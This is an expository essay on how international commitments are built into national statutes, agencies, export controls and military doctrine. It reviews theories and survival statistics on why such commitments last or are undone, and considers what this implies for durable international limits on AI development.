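# How international commitments are built into national law, bureaucracy and military doctrine, and what this implies for AI restraint

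## What it means to build a treaty into a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Most treaties achieve something only when customs officers, factory inspectors, judges, army commanders and other people inside each state act on them. Few of these people took part in the negotiations. Governments reach them by passing statutes, setting up offices, changing licensing procedures and rewriting military manuals. A domestic anchor is a statute, agency, administrative routine or body of military doctrine and training that carries out an international commitment. Lawyers and political scientists are interested in anchors because governments change. A promise that depends only on the convictions of the ministers who made it can end when they leave office, and an anchor might or might not keep it going.

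Artificial intelligence (AI) restraint means a binding limit on developing, deploying or using AI that a state accepts as part of an understanding with other states. The limit has to hold under every later government, because the knowledge of how to build a forbidden system would outlast any agreement and a single lapse could be enough for a state to build one. Durability also affects whether states agree in the first place, since a government that expects its rivals to drop the limit after their next election has little reason to accept it.

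### From signature to national law

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted by a United Nations conference in 1969, is the treaty that sets the rules for making and leaving treaties; the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the official British text (1980). A state usually begins by signing. Signature does not normally bind it to the treaty's terms, but Article 18 requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. By ratifying, the state gives the other states its consent to be bound, ordinarily by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. In the United States, the Senate consents by a two-thirds vote and the president ratifies, though Americans often speak of the Senate ratifying treaties. Raustiala (1995), in *The Domestication of International Commitments*, notes that a president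 may decline to ratify even after the Senate has consented.

A treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force, which can be long after they ratify. Britain ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in June 1971, and the convention entered into force in January 1980. Once a treaty is in force, each party must perform its obligations in good faith, and Article 27 of the convention bars a party from using its national law to justify a failure to do so.

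Each state largely decides for itself how to get its officials and citizens to comply with a treaty. In Britain the government makes treaties but only Parliament can change the law, so a treaty that alters private rights needs implementing legislation, a national law that gives the treaty effect inside the country. Under Article 55 of the French constitution, a treaty that France has duly ratified and published ranks above ordinary statutes, provided the other parties apply it too. Lawyers call the British system dualist and the French system monist, but the labels are rough. Until 1989, France's highest administrative court still applied later statutes over earlier treaties. Raustiala compared six Western countries and found their practice more alike than their constitutions, because in all six the executive keeps wide discretion over foreign affairs.

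The difference still matters for how long a rule lasts. Where a treaty applies directly and parliament has passed no statute, the rule ordinarily lapses in national law when the state validly withdraws from the treaty. If parliament has passed a statute, the state has to both withdraw from the treaty and repeal the statute to remove the rule.

The United States falls in between. Its Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but courts can apply only some of them, called self-executing treaties, without further legislation from Congress. That distinction decided *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a death-penalty case in the U.S. Supreme Court. Texas police had arrested José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, for murder and never told him that a treaty on consular relations entitled him to have Mexico's consulate informed. Mexico took his case and those of 50 others to the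 International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, which held in 2004 that the United States had to review the convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to the ruling. The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas.

Nobody disputed that the United States owed Mexico the review under international law. The Supreme Court had to decide whether that obligation was also law that a Texas court had to apply. Under the UN Charter a member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and Chief Justice John Roberts read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later. He added that the Charter's only remedy for non-compliance runs through the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Congress had passed no statute to carry out the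 judgment. The president could not give it domestic force himself, because turning a treaty that courts cannot apply directly into domestic law is a job for Congress. The justices left open whether the consular treaty itself is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it without a statute. With no domestic law requiring the review, Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which left the United States in breach of a judgment it accepted as binding.

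Many American commitments never reach the Senate. An executive agreement is an international agreement that the United States makes without the Senate's two-thirds vote, and *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* counts 524 of them in Barack Obama's first term. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue that nonbinding agreements, such as joint statements, increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements, and they assembled more than 3,000 examples. Courts cannot enforce a nonbinding agreement, so any legal force it has at home must come from an anchor.

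### Four anchors

On paper, a statute is the firmest way to build a treaty into a state. Prosecutors, judges and company lawyers apply it, mostly without thinking about diplomacy. Federal prosecutors once charged a woman who had smeared chemicals on a rival's door handle under the American statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty banning such weapons. The Supreme Court then read the statute more narrowly in *Bond v. United States* (2014). If a government proposed repealing such a statute, objections would come from legislators who voted for it, firms that have already paid to comply, and anyone who can sue under it.

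The power to repeal a treaty's implementing statute belongs to the legislature. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer 2019) calls it axiomatic in most countries that the executive cannot legislate, so a president who withdraws the country from a treaty cannot also cancel the statute. An exception is the American statute for the free-trade agreement with South Korea, which is written to end when the agreement does. A later legislature can repeal an implementing statute, and in American law a later federal statute overrides an earlier treaty even while the treaty still binds the country under international law. Italy is more protective in one respect, since its constitution forbids voters to repeal a treaty-implementing statute by referendum.

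An agency anchors a treaty in a state by employing people whose job is to carry it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to name a national authority, which carries out the treaty at home and deals with the treaty's international body. Its civil servants collect declarations from chemical plants, send them to the inspectorate in The Hague and receive visiting inspectors. The staff would object to closing the office, and so would the foreign inspectors, who would lose their counterpart. If a statute created the office, abolishing it normally takes another statute; if a minister's decree did, the minister can usually withdraw the decree. In both cases, the office is easier to weaken than to abolish, because whoever controls the budget can cut its funding.

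Export controls work through routine checks. A licensing officer compares each application with a list of controlled goods, customs officers check the shipment, and compliance staff inside the exporting firm do much of the screening beforehand. Many of the lists come from informal groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some forty states coordinate controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. Wassenaar is not a treaty, so its controls become legally binding only through national regulation. The firms that deal with the controls every day usually want them loosened, and resistance to dropping them comes mainly from defence ministries and from allied governments that keep to the same list. The controls are also easy to change. In the United States, the Commerce Department can amend its control list by regulation, without a vote in Congress, and officials can relax the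 policy one shipment at a time by approving licences that their predecessors would have refused.

Doctrine is the official written principles by which armed forces plan, train and fight. *Exploring U.S. Treaty Practice Through a Military Lens*, by the former US Army lawyers Corn and Brenner-Beck, says that commanders rarely ask whether a treaty is self-executing, the question that decided Medellín's case, and that they treat a treaty on the conduct of war as binding because the country has ratified it. Congress never passed a statute to implement the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war as a whole. A commander who sets up a prison camp follows an Army regulation that applies to all the services and repeats much of the convention. Military lawyers and officers who learned the rules in training are the most likely to object to a change. The Secretary of Defense can amend the regulation,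 but the treaty duty behind it remains unless the country renounces the convention or Congress legislates against it.

These anchors can also support one another. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 limited interrogators of prisoners in military custody to the techniques listed in the Army's interrogation manual, which follows the Geneva standard for prisoners of war. After that, the defence secretary could not lawfully approve a technique that the manual left out. But the Defense Department could still rewrite the manual without asking Congress, and the Army issued a new version in September 2006.

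### Four ways to undo a commitment

Exit is formal withdrawal from a treaty or international organization under its terms. On 7 March 2005, one week after the memorandum on Medellín and the other prisoners, the Bush administration gave notice that it was leaving the Optional Protocol, which had let Mexico bring its case. To withdraw, a foreign minister need only send a short notice, and after a waiting period, often six months or a year, the treaty no longer binds the state's future conduct. Treaties that don't mention withdrawal are harder to leave, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal from them only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

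National law restricts withdrawal from treaties less than one might expect. Parliaments have taken a growing part in making treaties, a trend that *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* traces across 101 countries between 1815 and 2013, but the decision to leave has stayed largely with executives. Helfer reports that only 43 of 190 written constitutions mention withdrawal, and that in most of the countries without any rule the executive alone has done it. The US Constitution does not mention withdrawal, and when President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether he could, and the termination took effect. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) counts at least 12 major agreements that the first Trump administration left, five of them treaties with Senate consent. However, Schmidt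 argues in *Damaged Relations* that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it.

Courts have sometimes hindered governments trying to leave treaties. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court required Parliament's approval before the government could give notice of leaving the European Union, and Parliament gave it. South Africa's government gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. The High Court held the notice unconstitutional the following February, and the government revoked it.

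Repeal or revocation removes the domestic rule itself. Legislatures repeal statutes, while a US president can revoke an executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch, with a signature. Canada's Parliament repealed its Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act in June 2012, six months after the government gave notice of leaving the Kyoto climate treaty, and Canada remained a party to the treaty for another six months without the statute. A country can also leave a treaty while its statute remains in force. Helfer notes that if South Africa's government had defied the High Court, the country would have left the International Criminal Court in October 2017 with its implementing statute still in effect.

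A government can also hollow out a rule or agency, leaving it formally in place but taking away its staff, money, authority or accepted meaning. In early 2002 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the Geneva Conventions did not protect captured al Qaeda and Taliban fighters, and President Bush adopted much of their reasoning in an order that February. The United States did not withdraw from any treaty, and the Army's prisoner regulation stayed on the books. Corn and Brenner-Beck take some comfort from the fact that the lawyers argued that the conventions did not apply, and never that the government could ignore them. They also stress how fast the Pentagon moved after the Supreme Court ruled in June 2006 that the conventions' minimum standard of humane treatment did cover these prisoners. The Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered compliance on 7 July, but that was more than four years after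 Bush's order, and it took a lawsuit.

Drift happens when the world changes but a rule's text does not, so the rule loses effect without anyone deciding to weaken it. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but countries' routines for declaring chemicals rely on lists of named substances. The Novichoks, a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists, were not on those lists. The convention's members added them only in 2019, after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

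Exit and repeal are easy to count because they leave dated public records, but hollowing and drift leave no such records. A count of treaties and statutes still in force will therefore include some that no longer have much effect.

### The selection problem

States choose which commitments to anchor, and they may anchor the ones they already meant to keep. Suppose a country that neither has nor wants chemical weapons joins the ban, passes a criminal statute and opens an office. Its neighbour, which has a stockpile and a nervous general staff, also joins but does neither. Thirty years later the first country still complies and the second has cheated. The statute and the office may have made no difference, because the two governments wanted different things from the start. The main difficulty with nearly all the evidence on the subject is therefore that the survival of an anchored commitment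 does not prove that the anchor caused it.

Some scholars build on this observation to argue that an executive who uses up political influence to win a legislature's approval for a treaty shows other governments that the promise is serious. *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021) lists weaknesses in this argument. A leader who stands to gain a great deal from cheating may seek approval anyway. And even if the leader is sincere, other governments learn nothing about the preferences of the leader's successors, which affect whether the commitment lasts.

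Selection can also make anchors look weaker than they are. Some scholars hold that new democracies bind themselves to human rights treaties because their leaders fear what a later government might do. If so, anchors are most common where commitments are most at risk, and a count of failures would understate their effect.

Cope and colleagues found, in data on 108 countries over nearly two centuries, that general rules, such as whether treaties apply directly, mostly came from legal traditions and colonial rule and seldom from a strategy to look reliable. This helps a little when comparing countries, since a former colony that inherited such a rule did not pick it because it meant to keep its promises. But the colony inherited its courts and much of its legal system at the same time, so the comparison cannot fully separate the rule's effect from theirs. Each government also still chooses whether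 to pass a serious statute for a particular treaty, and researchers who compare countries can only partly correct for that choice with statistics.

Cases in which a government stopped wanting a commitment that was still built into the state are more informative. South Africa's government, for example, tried to leave the International Criminal Court, but the country stayed in. It is hard to say how much of that outcome was due to the implementing statute and how much to the government's willingness to obey a judge.

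## Theories of why embedded rules last, and the case against them

The judges in Pretoria who stopped South Africa from leaving the International Criminal Court could not force the government to obey, but it did. Scholars disagree about why governments comply in such cases. Some hold that officials gradually come to treat an outside rule as part of their own law, procedures or professional values, which lawyers call internalization. Others point to how many people would have to agree to remove the rule, or to who would lose if it were removed. Sceptics reply that governments mostly keep the rules that require little sacrifice.

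### Habit and legal routine

The best-known account of internalization is by Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the State Department's chief lawyer. Koh (1999), in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, points out that domestic law is not perfectly enforced either. Indiana, where he was lecturing, has burglars, but nobody concludes that it has no law against burglary. Most people keep most laws with no police officer in sight. He therefore distinguishes complying with a rule from obeying it. A driver who brakes on seeing a patrol car complies, while one who keeps to the limit on an empty road obeys, because the limit has become part of how that person drives. His scale also has two lower levels, for people who follow a rule only when it is convenient and people whose conduct matches it by coincidence.

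He argues that states move up this scale through a three-step "transnational legal process". The first step is interaction, in which an activist group, a private litigant or another government brings a state before a body that can interpret the rule, such as a court, a legislature or a UN commission. The second is interpretation, in which that body decides what the rule requires in the case. The third is internalization, in which those who brought the case try to get the decision into the state's own law and procedures, so that officials follow it as a domestic duty.

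Torture is one of Koh's examples. In 1980 a federal appeals court allowed Paraguayans to sue a Paraguayan official in the United States for torture, and other American courts followed. Congress drew on those rulings in the early 1990s when it passed a statute for torture victims. Koh credits the statute with helping to persuade sceptical officials in George H. W. Bush's administration to accept ratification of the UN convention against torture.

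Internalization can be social, political or legal. It is social when the public sees a rule as so legitimate that people generally follow it, political when leaders accept the rule and argue for it as government policy, and legal when executive action, legislation or court rulings make it part of domestic law. These can happen in different orders. American officials helped draft the convention against genocide in 1948, and the public had long accepted the norm by the time the United States ratified the convention and wrote it into criminal law in 1988.

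A rule that leaders have accepted but not written into law is easier to reverse. The Clinton administration committed the United States to stop using antipersonnel landmines outside Korea by 2003 and to sign the treaty banning them by 2006. Koh thought the government might fully obey the treaty within a decade. The next administration dropped the pledge in 2004, and the United States did not sign by 2006.

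His account of government offices is most relevant to agencies and routines. Ministries employ lawyers to keep policy within international rules that have become domestic law. Ministries also write standard procedures, as companies do for workplace safety, and later decisions build on them. Because rules on different subjects are connected, an official who departs from one runs into trouble elsewhere, and colleagues press for a return to usual practice.

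In one example, President Ronald Reagan extended American territorial waters from three miles to twelve in 1988, and the new limit became part of the Coast Guard's operating procedures. In May 1992 the government began stopping Haitian refugees on the high seas and sending them straight back, while those who reached territorial waters got a hearing in the United States. That November the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and planned to return its passengers. Then a senior Justice Department official learned of a 1988 legal opinion on the limit, the Coast Guard consulted the lawyers, and the crew brought the boat ashore, where the passengers got a hearing. The rule had only limited success. It worked because someone remembered the opinion, and the Coast Guard kept returning people it stopped farther out.

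Koh and his students had gone to court to stop those returns. The United States had accepted the 1951 Refugee Convention's ban on sending refugees back to their persecutors, and Congress had put it into an immigration statute, so the ban already had the kind of legal anchor that Koh's theory recommends. The government argued that the ban did not apply on the high seas, and in 1993 the Supreme Court agreed. International bodies condemned the returns, the Congressional Black Caucus and other groups campaigned against them, and in the autumn of 1994 the Clinton administration changed its policy and intervened in Haiti. Koh treats this as his process working slowly, but ordinary domestic politics explains it about as well.

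Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that officials can keep to a treaty out of habit, without being won over to it. Reassessing whether a treaty is still worth keeping takes time that ministries would rather spend on urgent matters, so they follow the rule unless something has clearly changed. Officials who dislike the treaty rarely propose breaking it. They argue about what its words mean instead, and anyone who does propose an open breach has a great deal of persuading to do. The people who negotiate a treaty also often run it afterwards, which encourages compliance. For most of the first decade of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, its meetings resembled a reunion of its drafters, who would have found a violation personally embarrassing. That protection presumably weakened as they retired.

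Chayes and Chayes argue that most breaches are not deliberate, and result mainly from ambiguous wording, the time that social and economic change takes, and governments' lack of means to do what they promised. Any state can refrain from testing a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide means regulating power stations and drivers, which takes legislation, technical staff and money. Scholars call this approach managed compliance because its remedy is help and consultation, with little punishment.

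The Reagan administration's missile-defence programme shows how a compliance routine can work under leaders who dislike the rule. The administration wanted to read the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty broadly enough to allow full testing of a space-based system, but Congress insisted on the traditional, narrower reading. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, to check each proposed test against a set of internal rules. The unit held the programme back, and Chayes and Chayes accept that its staff applied the rules conscientiously. But it also let the administration say that it was in compliance, even though the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and they depended on design details that outsiders could not necessarily see.

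The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner doubt that habit explains much. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they argue that states follow international rules when doing so serves their interests, and that apparent obedience is mostly coincidence, coordination, or pressure from a stronger state. Posner has complained that Koh never explains how judges and officials become habituated, which leaves a theory that people obey because they are used to obeying. He also objects that Koh argues by example. One of Koh's examples was the Clinton administration's return to the traditional reading of the ABM treaty, but the United States left the treaty in 2002.

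The effort of reconsidering a policy partly answers the first complaint, because it is a fairly ordinary mechanism. The complaint about examples is harder to answer. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, and they defend a tendency to comply only as a plausible and useful working assumption. They do cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty theoretically interesting cases in two hundred years of American foreign policy in which a commitment was inconvenient and the government seriously considered breaking it. The low number could mean that habit is strong or, equally, that few commitments are ever inconvenient.

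The two camps agree on the facts more than they seem to. The political scientist Beth Simmons, reviewing the literature, notes that leading theorists who explain state conduct by power would admit that compliance is fairly widespread. The camps mainly disagree about whether officials keep following a rule out of habit once they have stopped to reconsider it. A Coast Guard officer will follow the manual on an ordinary day because it saves thinking through each decision. A president who has decided that a treaty endangers the country has already done that thinking, so habit no longer saves any effort. The president still has to persuade others, and how hard that is depends on who they are.

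### Social pressure and paper compliance

Other scholars argue that the pressure comes from abroad. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a life cycle for norms, or shared standards of proper conduct. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt a norm for domestic reasons. Once enough have joined, others follow in a cascade, even where nobody at home is asking for it, because their leaders want to look legitimate and dislike standing out. Eventually people stop thinking of the norm as a choice, partly because lawyers and officers learn it in their professional training. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro has argued, however, that armed forces' own preferred way of fighting matters more than the strength of an international norm. If the life-cycle account is right, two countries with identical statutes may differ a good deal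 in how firmly they hold to them, because an early adopter probably has a domestic constituency for the rule and a late one may have none.

*How to Influence States* (2004), by the law professors Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, distinguishes acculturation from coercion and persuasion. Under acculturation, a government copies what respected governments do, without being threatened and without its officials necessarily believing in the rule. Laws spread quickly this way, but practice does not spread well. Goodman and Jinks use "decoupling", a term from organizational sociology, for cases where a government adopts a law and carries on as before. An example would be a chemical weapons office with one official and no budget.

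Decoupled laws, which exist on paper but change little in practice, tend to stay in force because governments have little reason to repeal them. They can still have some effect, by giving people outside the government a basis for suing or junior officials a reason to ask for staff. In South Africa, an opposition party took the government to court over its withdrawal from the International Criminal Court. Such lawsuits work only where courts are independent and someone is willing to bring the case, so paper laws probably matter least in the countries where governments most need restraining.

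### Vetoes and vested interests

A rule can also last because the people or bodies whose consent is needed to remove it, known as veto players, don't all agree to do so. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that the more of them a country has, and the further apart their views, the harder it is to change existing policy. By this measure, an American statute, which normally takes both houses of Congress and the president to repeal, is much harder to undo than an export-control list.

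Constitutions can add to the obstacles. Ginsburg's *Locking in Democracy* treats a constitution as a way for its drafters to bind later politicians, and argues that clauses on international law do this unusually well because they put a policy beyond any domestic actor's control. His evidence suggests that new democracies, which have the most to prove, tend to be more open to customary international law. How tightly such a clause binds depends on where it ranks treaties. Dutch statutes that conflict with a treaty do not apply. In Germany a treaty has the same rank as a statute and the later of the two prevails, so an ordinary majority can override a treaty in domestic law.

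Veto players protect whatever rule is currently in force, good or bad. After the Supreme Court accepted the government's reading of the refugee statute, opponents needed a new act of Congress to remove the resulting exception, and their attempts failed. Vetoes also do little to prevent hollowing, which rarely needs anyone else's consent.

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on the politics around it. Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) argues that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes less than they had hoped because the programmes had created large groups of people who depended on them and would punish politicians for cuts. A weapons ban creates few such defenders, because its benefit is spread over everyone, nobody receives a regular payment from it, and the people who notice it every day are mostly those it burdens.

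Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a study of what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them, suggests a way around this problem. He found that reforms lasted when firms reorganized their business around them, as airlines did after deregulation. By that logic, whether a treaty rule lasts depends heavily on whether firms pay the cost of complying once or every year. A manufacturer that has already rebuilt its plant has reason to keep the rule, which stops rivals from undercutting it with the old process. An exporter that loses sales every year under a licensing rule keeps wanting the rule removed, however old it is.

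### The shallow-treaty objection

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make the most damaging criticism of managed compliance in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept that states keep nearly all their treaties, but argue that states avoid promises they expect to break. They compare this to a school board member who finds no more mistakes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent and concludes that rehearsing is useless, overlooking that the orchestra may have switched to easier music. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. High compliance with shallow treaties therefore reveals little about whether states would comply with a deep one.

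They support this with a model of two countries that each want high tariffs of their own and low tariffs from the other. Without a treaty, both charge 100 percent. A treaty holds only if the one-time gain from cheating is smaller than the loss from the retaliation that follows. For a 5 percent cut in tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper cuts need longer retaliation. Even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent, because the countries discount the future. At the model's interest rate of 5 percent, a loss repeated every period from the next one on counts only 19 times as much as the same loss suffered once.

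American arms control up to the mid-1980s fits this argument. The first agreement limiting strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly the existing level, and its successor let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 percent. Downs and colleagues also deny that breaches are mostly innocent. Vague wording does not explain why, under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent and two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000.

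The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the first START treaty are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. START cut warheads by about 40 percent, and neither treaty had much provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system that built those arsenals no longer existed, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. That is fair, but it also means that the best counterexamples to their argument can't be tested.

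A treaty's depth can also change after signature. The ABM treaty constrained the United States fairly little in 1972, when no one could build a missile defence that worked well, and a lot by the mid-1980s, when the president wanted one. A rule can therefore acquire its statute, office or review procedure while it is easy to follow, years before a government first has a strong reason to break it. Selection at the time of signing explains why states accepted the rule, but it explains less well why the rule still held once it had become hard to follow.

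Downs and colleagues even allow that enforcement can come through national law. They point out that as European integration deepened, enforcement took the form of European law entering the legal systems of member states. On their reasoning, a statute strengthens a commitment if someone outside the executive can use it to punish a breach, but adds little if only the government can invoke it.

### What the theories imply about reversal

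Few of these scholars wrote about reversal directly, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Theory | Who resists | How an anchor fails | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh on internalization | Government lawyers, judges, groups that can sue | Slowly, with legal friction and partial returns to the rule | Pledges that nobody has turned into law or procedure |
| Chayes and Chayes on managed compliance | Officials who run the routine | By reinterpretation or lack of means, seldom by open breach | Vague rules and understaffed agencies |
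| Finnemore and Sikkink on the norm life cycle | Campaigners and foreign critics early on, professionals later | Fast while people still debate the norm, very slowly afterwards | Laws of late adopters with no supporters at home |
| Goodman and Jinks on acculturation | Governments whose good opinion the state wants | Practice lapses while the text stays | Practice; statutes go last |
| Tsebelis on veto players | Anyone whose consent the change needs | Suddenly, once they all agree | Executive orders, regulations and manuals |
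| Pierson on policy feedback | People and firms with a stake in the rule | Less easily with each year that passes | Young rules, and rules with recurring costs |
| Goldsmith and Posner on state interest | Nobody with much influence on the outcome | Soon after interests change | The costliest rules, whatever their legal form |
| Downs and colleagues on enforcement | Whoever can punish a breach | When cheating gains more than punishment costs | Deep commitments with weak enforcement |

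Most of these theories predict that an executive order will be revoked before a statute is repealed, so finding that pattern would do little to help choose among them. Military doctrine is a better test. If formal consent matters most, a manual that a defence secretary can amend alone should be about as fragile as an executive order. If professional training matters more, officers should keep applying the old rule and object to the new one, and doctrine should be among the last anchors to fail.

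Another test is whether rules become less likely to end as they age, though the results can mislead. If rules gain defenders or become habitual, their hazard rate (the chance that a rule in force at the start of a year will end during it) should fall with age. Veto player theory gives no reason for such a fall and some reason for the rate to jump after elections. However, the rate can also fall through selection alone, because weaker rules tend to end first. Suppose that half of a group of commitments have a constant 20 percent chance of ending each year and the other half a constant 2 percent chance. In the first year, 11 percent of the group end. By the eleventh year, most of the weak ones have gone, and only about 4 percent of the remainder end, although no commitment has become stronger.

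The clearest test is what happens to the domestic rule after a government leaves the treaty. If states keep rules only while the rules suit them, the statute, office and routine should soon be abolished or fall out of use. If officials and courts have come to accept the rule as their own, they should keep applying it after the international obligation ends.

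## Survival statistics for treaties, executive orders and agencies

Several of these predictions are about how long a commitment lasts and at what age it is most likely to end. Researchers have used survival analysis, a method that medical statisticians developed to follow patients from diagnosis to death, to study when American treaties, presidential orders and federal agencies end.

Researchers use survival analysis because averages can understate how long agreements last when some are still in force. Suppose a researcher follows five agreements for 30 years. Three end, after three, five and eight years, and the other two are still in force when the study stops. The three that ended lasted a little over five years on average, but that figure leaves out the two most durable agreements. Counting those two as 30-year agreements would still understate their duration, because they may last much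 longer. Statisticians call agreements that outlast the study censored. For each year of an agreement's life, survival analysis calculates the hazard rate, which is the share of agreements in force at the start of that year that ended during it. A censored agreement counts among those at risk in every year the researcher observed it, and is then removed from the calculation without being counted as ended.

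Multiplying the yearly survival shares together gives the chance of lasting a given number of years. If 2 percent of agreements end each year, the chance that one lasts ten years is 0.98 to the power of ten, or about 82 percent.

To compare kinds of commitment, most of the studies below use the proportional hazards model of the statistician David Cox:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the ordinary risk of ending at age t, and x marks a feature, such as 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. The researcher estimates β from the data. If β is −1.2, then e^(−1.2) is about 0.3, so a treaty's risk of ending is about 30 percent of that of an executive agreement of the same age. The model makes no assumption about how the ordinary risk changes with age, but it assumes that the feature multiplies that risk by the same factor at every age.

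### Treaties and executive agreements

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko applied this model to 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. Only about 5 percent of them went through the Senate as treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the yearly list of agreements that the State Department considers in force. By the end of the period, 20 percent of all the agreements had dropped off, at an average age of 7.3 years. That is a little over 1 percent a year.

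Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. The gap remained in comparisons of agreements signed under the same president, on the same subject and with the same partner country, and after allowing for the president's strength in the Senate. The list does not mark which executive agreements rest on the president's authority alone, so a deliberately harsh test discarded the shortest-lived 10 percent of executive agreements as if they were all of that type. A substantial gap remained.

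Nyarko attributes the gap to signalling, because the effort of winning Senate consent screens out presidents who don't care much about the agreement. If that is right, the gap should be widest when the president has little support in the Senate. It was slightly wider then. A treaty's risk was about 27 percent of an executive agreement's when the president's position was weak and about 31 percent when it was strong. He calls this evidence preliminary because no president's party came near two-thirds of the seats in those years.

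To show how large the gap is, he plotted survival curves for a "typical" agreement, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan, based on the most common values in his data. He gives such an executive agreement a 50 percent chance of breaking down by 2012 and a treaty a 15 percent chance. These two figures are almost certainly mislabelled. The same passage also gives figures of 40 and 14 percent, and the two pairs fit together if 50 and 15 percent are cumulative hazards, which are the yearly risks added up. A cumulative hazard overstates the probability of ending because each year's risk applies only to the agreements that have lasted until then. On this reading, the chance of ending by 2012 was 40 percent for the executive agreement and 14 percent for the treaty.

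The choice of reading matters much for only one of the two instruments. The table spreads the losses evenly over 30 years, so each agreement faces the same risk every year.

| Agreement | Chance of ending within 30 years | Implied yearly hazard | Still in force after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 14% | 0.5% | 90% |
| Executive agreement | 40% | 1.7% | 71% |
| Treaty, figures as labelled | 15% | 0.5% | 90% |
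| Executive agreement, figures as labelled | 50% | 2.3% | 63% |

A constant hazard, meaning the same risk of ending every year, simplifies the arithmetic but describes few real agreements. An agreement with a five-year term has almost no risk of ending in its first four years, then ends on schedule unless the parties renew it. Spreading that risk evenly over the five years overstates it in the early ones. An average hazard also combines strong commitments with weak ones, and nobody signing a new agreement knows which kind it is.

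A 30-year average can also be accurate and still give no warning that political change will end many agreements at once. Most of the danger to an agreement that a president dislikes comes on inauguration day, and it comes for many agreements together. The first Trump administration, for example, left at least a dozen major ones. The modelled treaty is also unusual, because the Senate votes on only about 1 percent of American defence agreements. Its survival curve therefore depends heavily on inferences from treaties about taxes, extradition and other subjects.

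A limit on AI would also need several states to keep it at the same time, and a single exit could undo it. Suppose five states each had a 90 percent chance of staying in for 20 years, and each decided independently. The chance that all five stayed would be about 60 percent. If each had the executive agreement's 71 percent chance, it would be 18 percent. Real states don't decide independently, since one departure gives the others a reason to leave, and nobody has shown that the American rates hold elsewhere.

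### Whether a longer life means a stronger promise

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Her database holds 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection, and the negotiators set an end date for most of them. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on American farm surpluses, each with new quantities and conditions. A yearly list of agreements in force would show several short-lived agreements, but the two governments saw one continuing arrangement that they adjusted every few years as harvests and prices changed.

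Koremenos argues that, in general, a short term can make a promise more believable. Under the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, exporting countries accepted quotas meant to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and did not want to be held to small ones. No permanent division would have satisfied both groups, but both could accept one that would soon be renegotiated. In later rounds, Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent to 30.8 percent. The United States no longer needed the scheme once the problem behind it had passed, which Koremenos compares to a patient who stops going to hospital because a broken limb has healed.

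Koremenos predicts fixed terms wherever the parties cannot foresee how their gains and losses from an agreement will change. Among the 76 agreements in her database that include the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to deal with such unpredictable subjects, and much more likely to have an end date. So at least part of the gap that Nyarko measured exists because more executive agreements were designed to expire. Koremenos did not add intended duration to Nyarko's survival model and rerun it, so it is not clear how much of the gap would remain. AI is highly unpredictable, so by her argument a five-year term in an AI agreement might reflect that more than any lack of resolve. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

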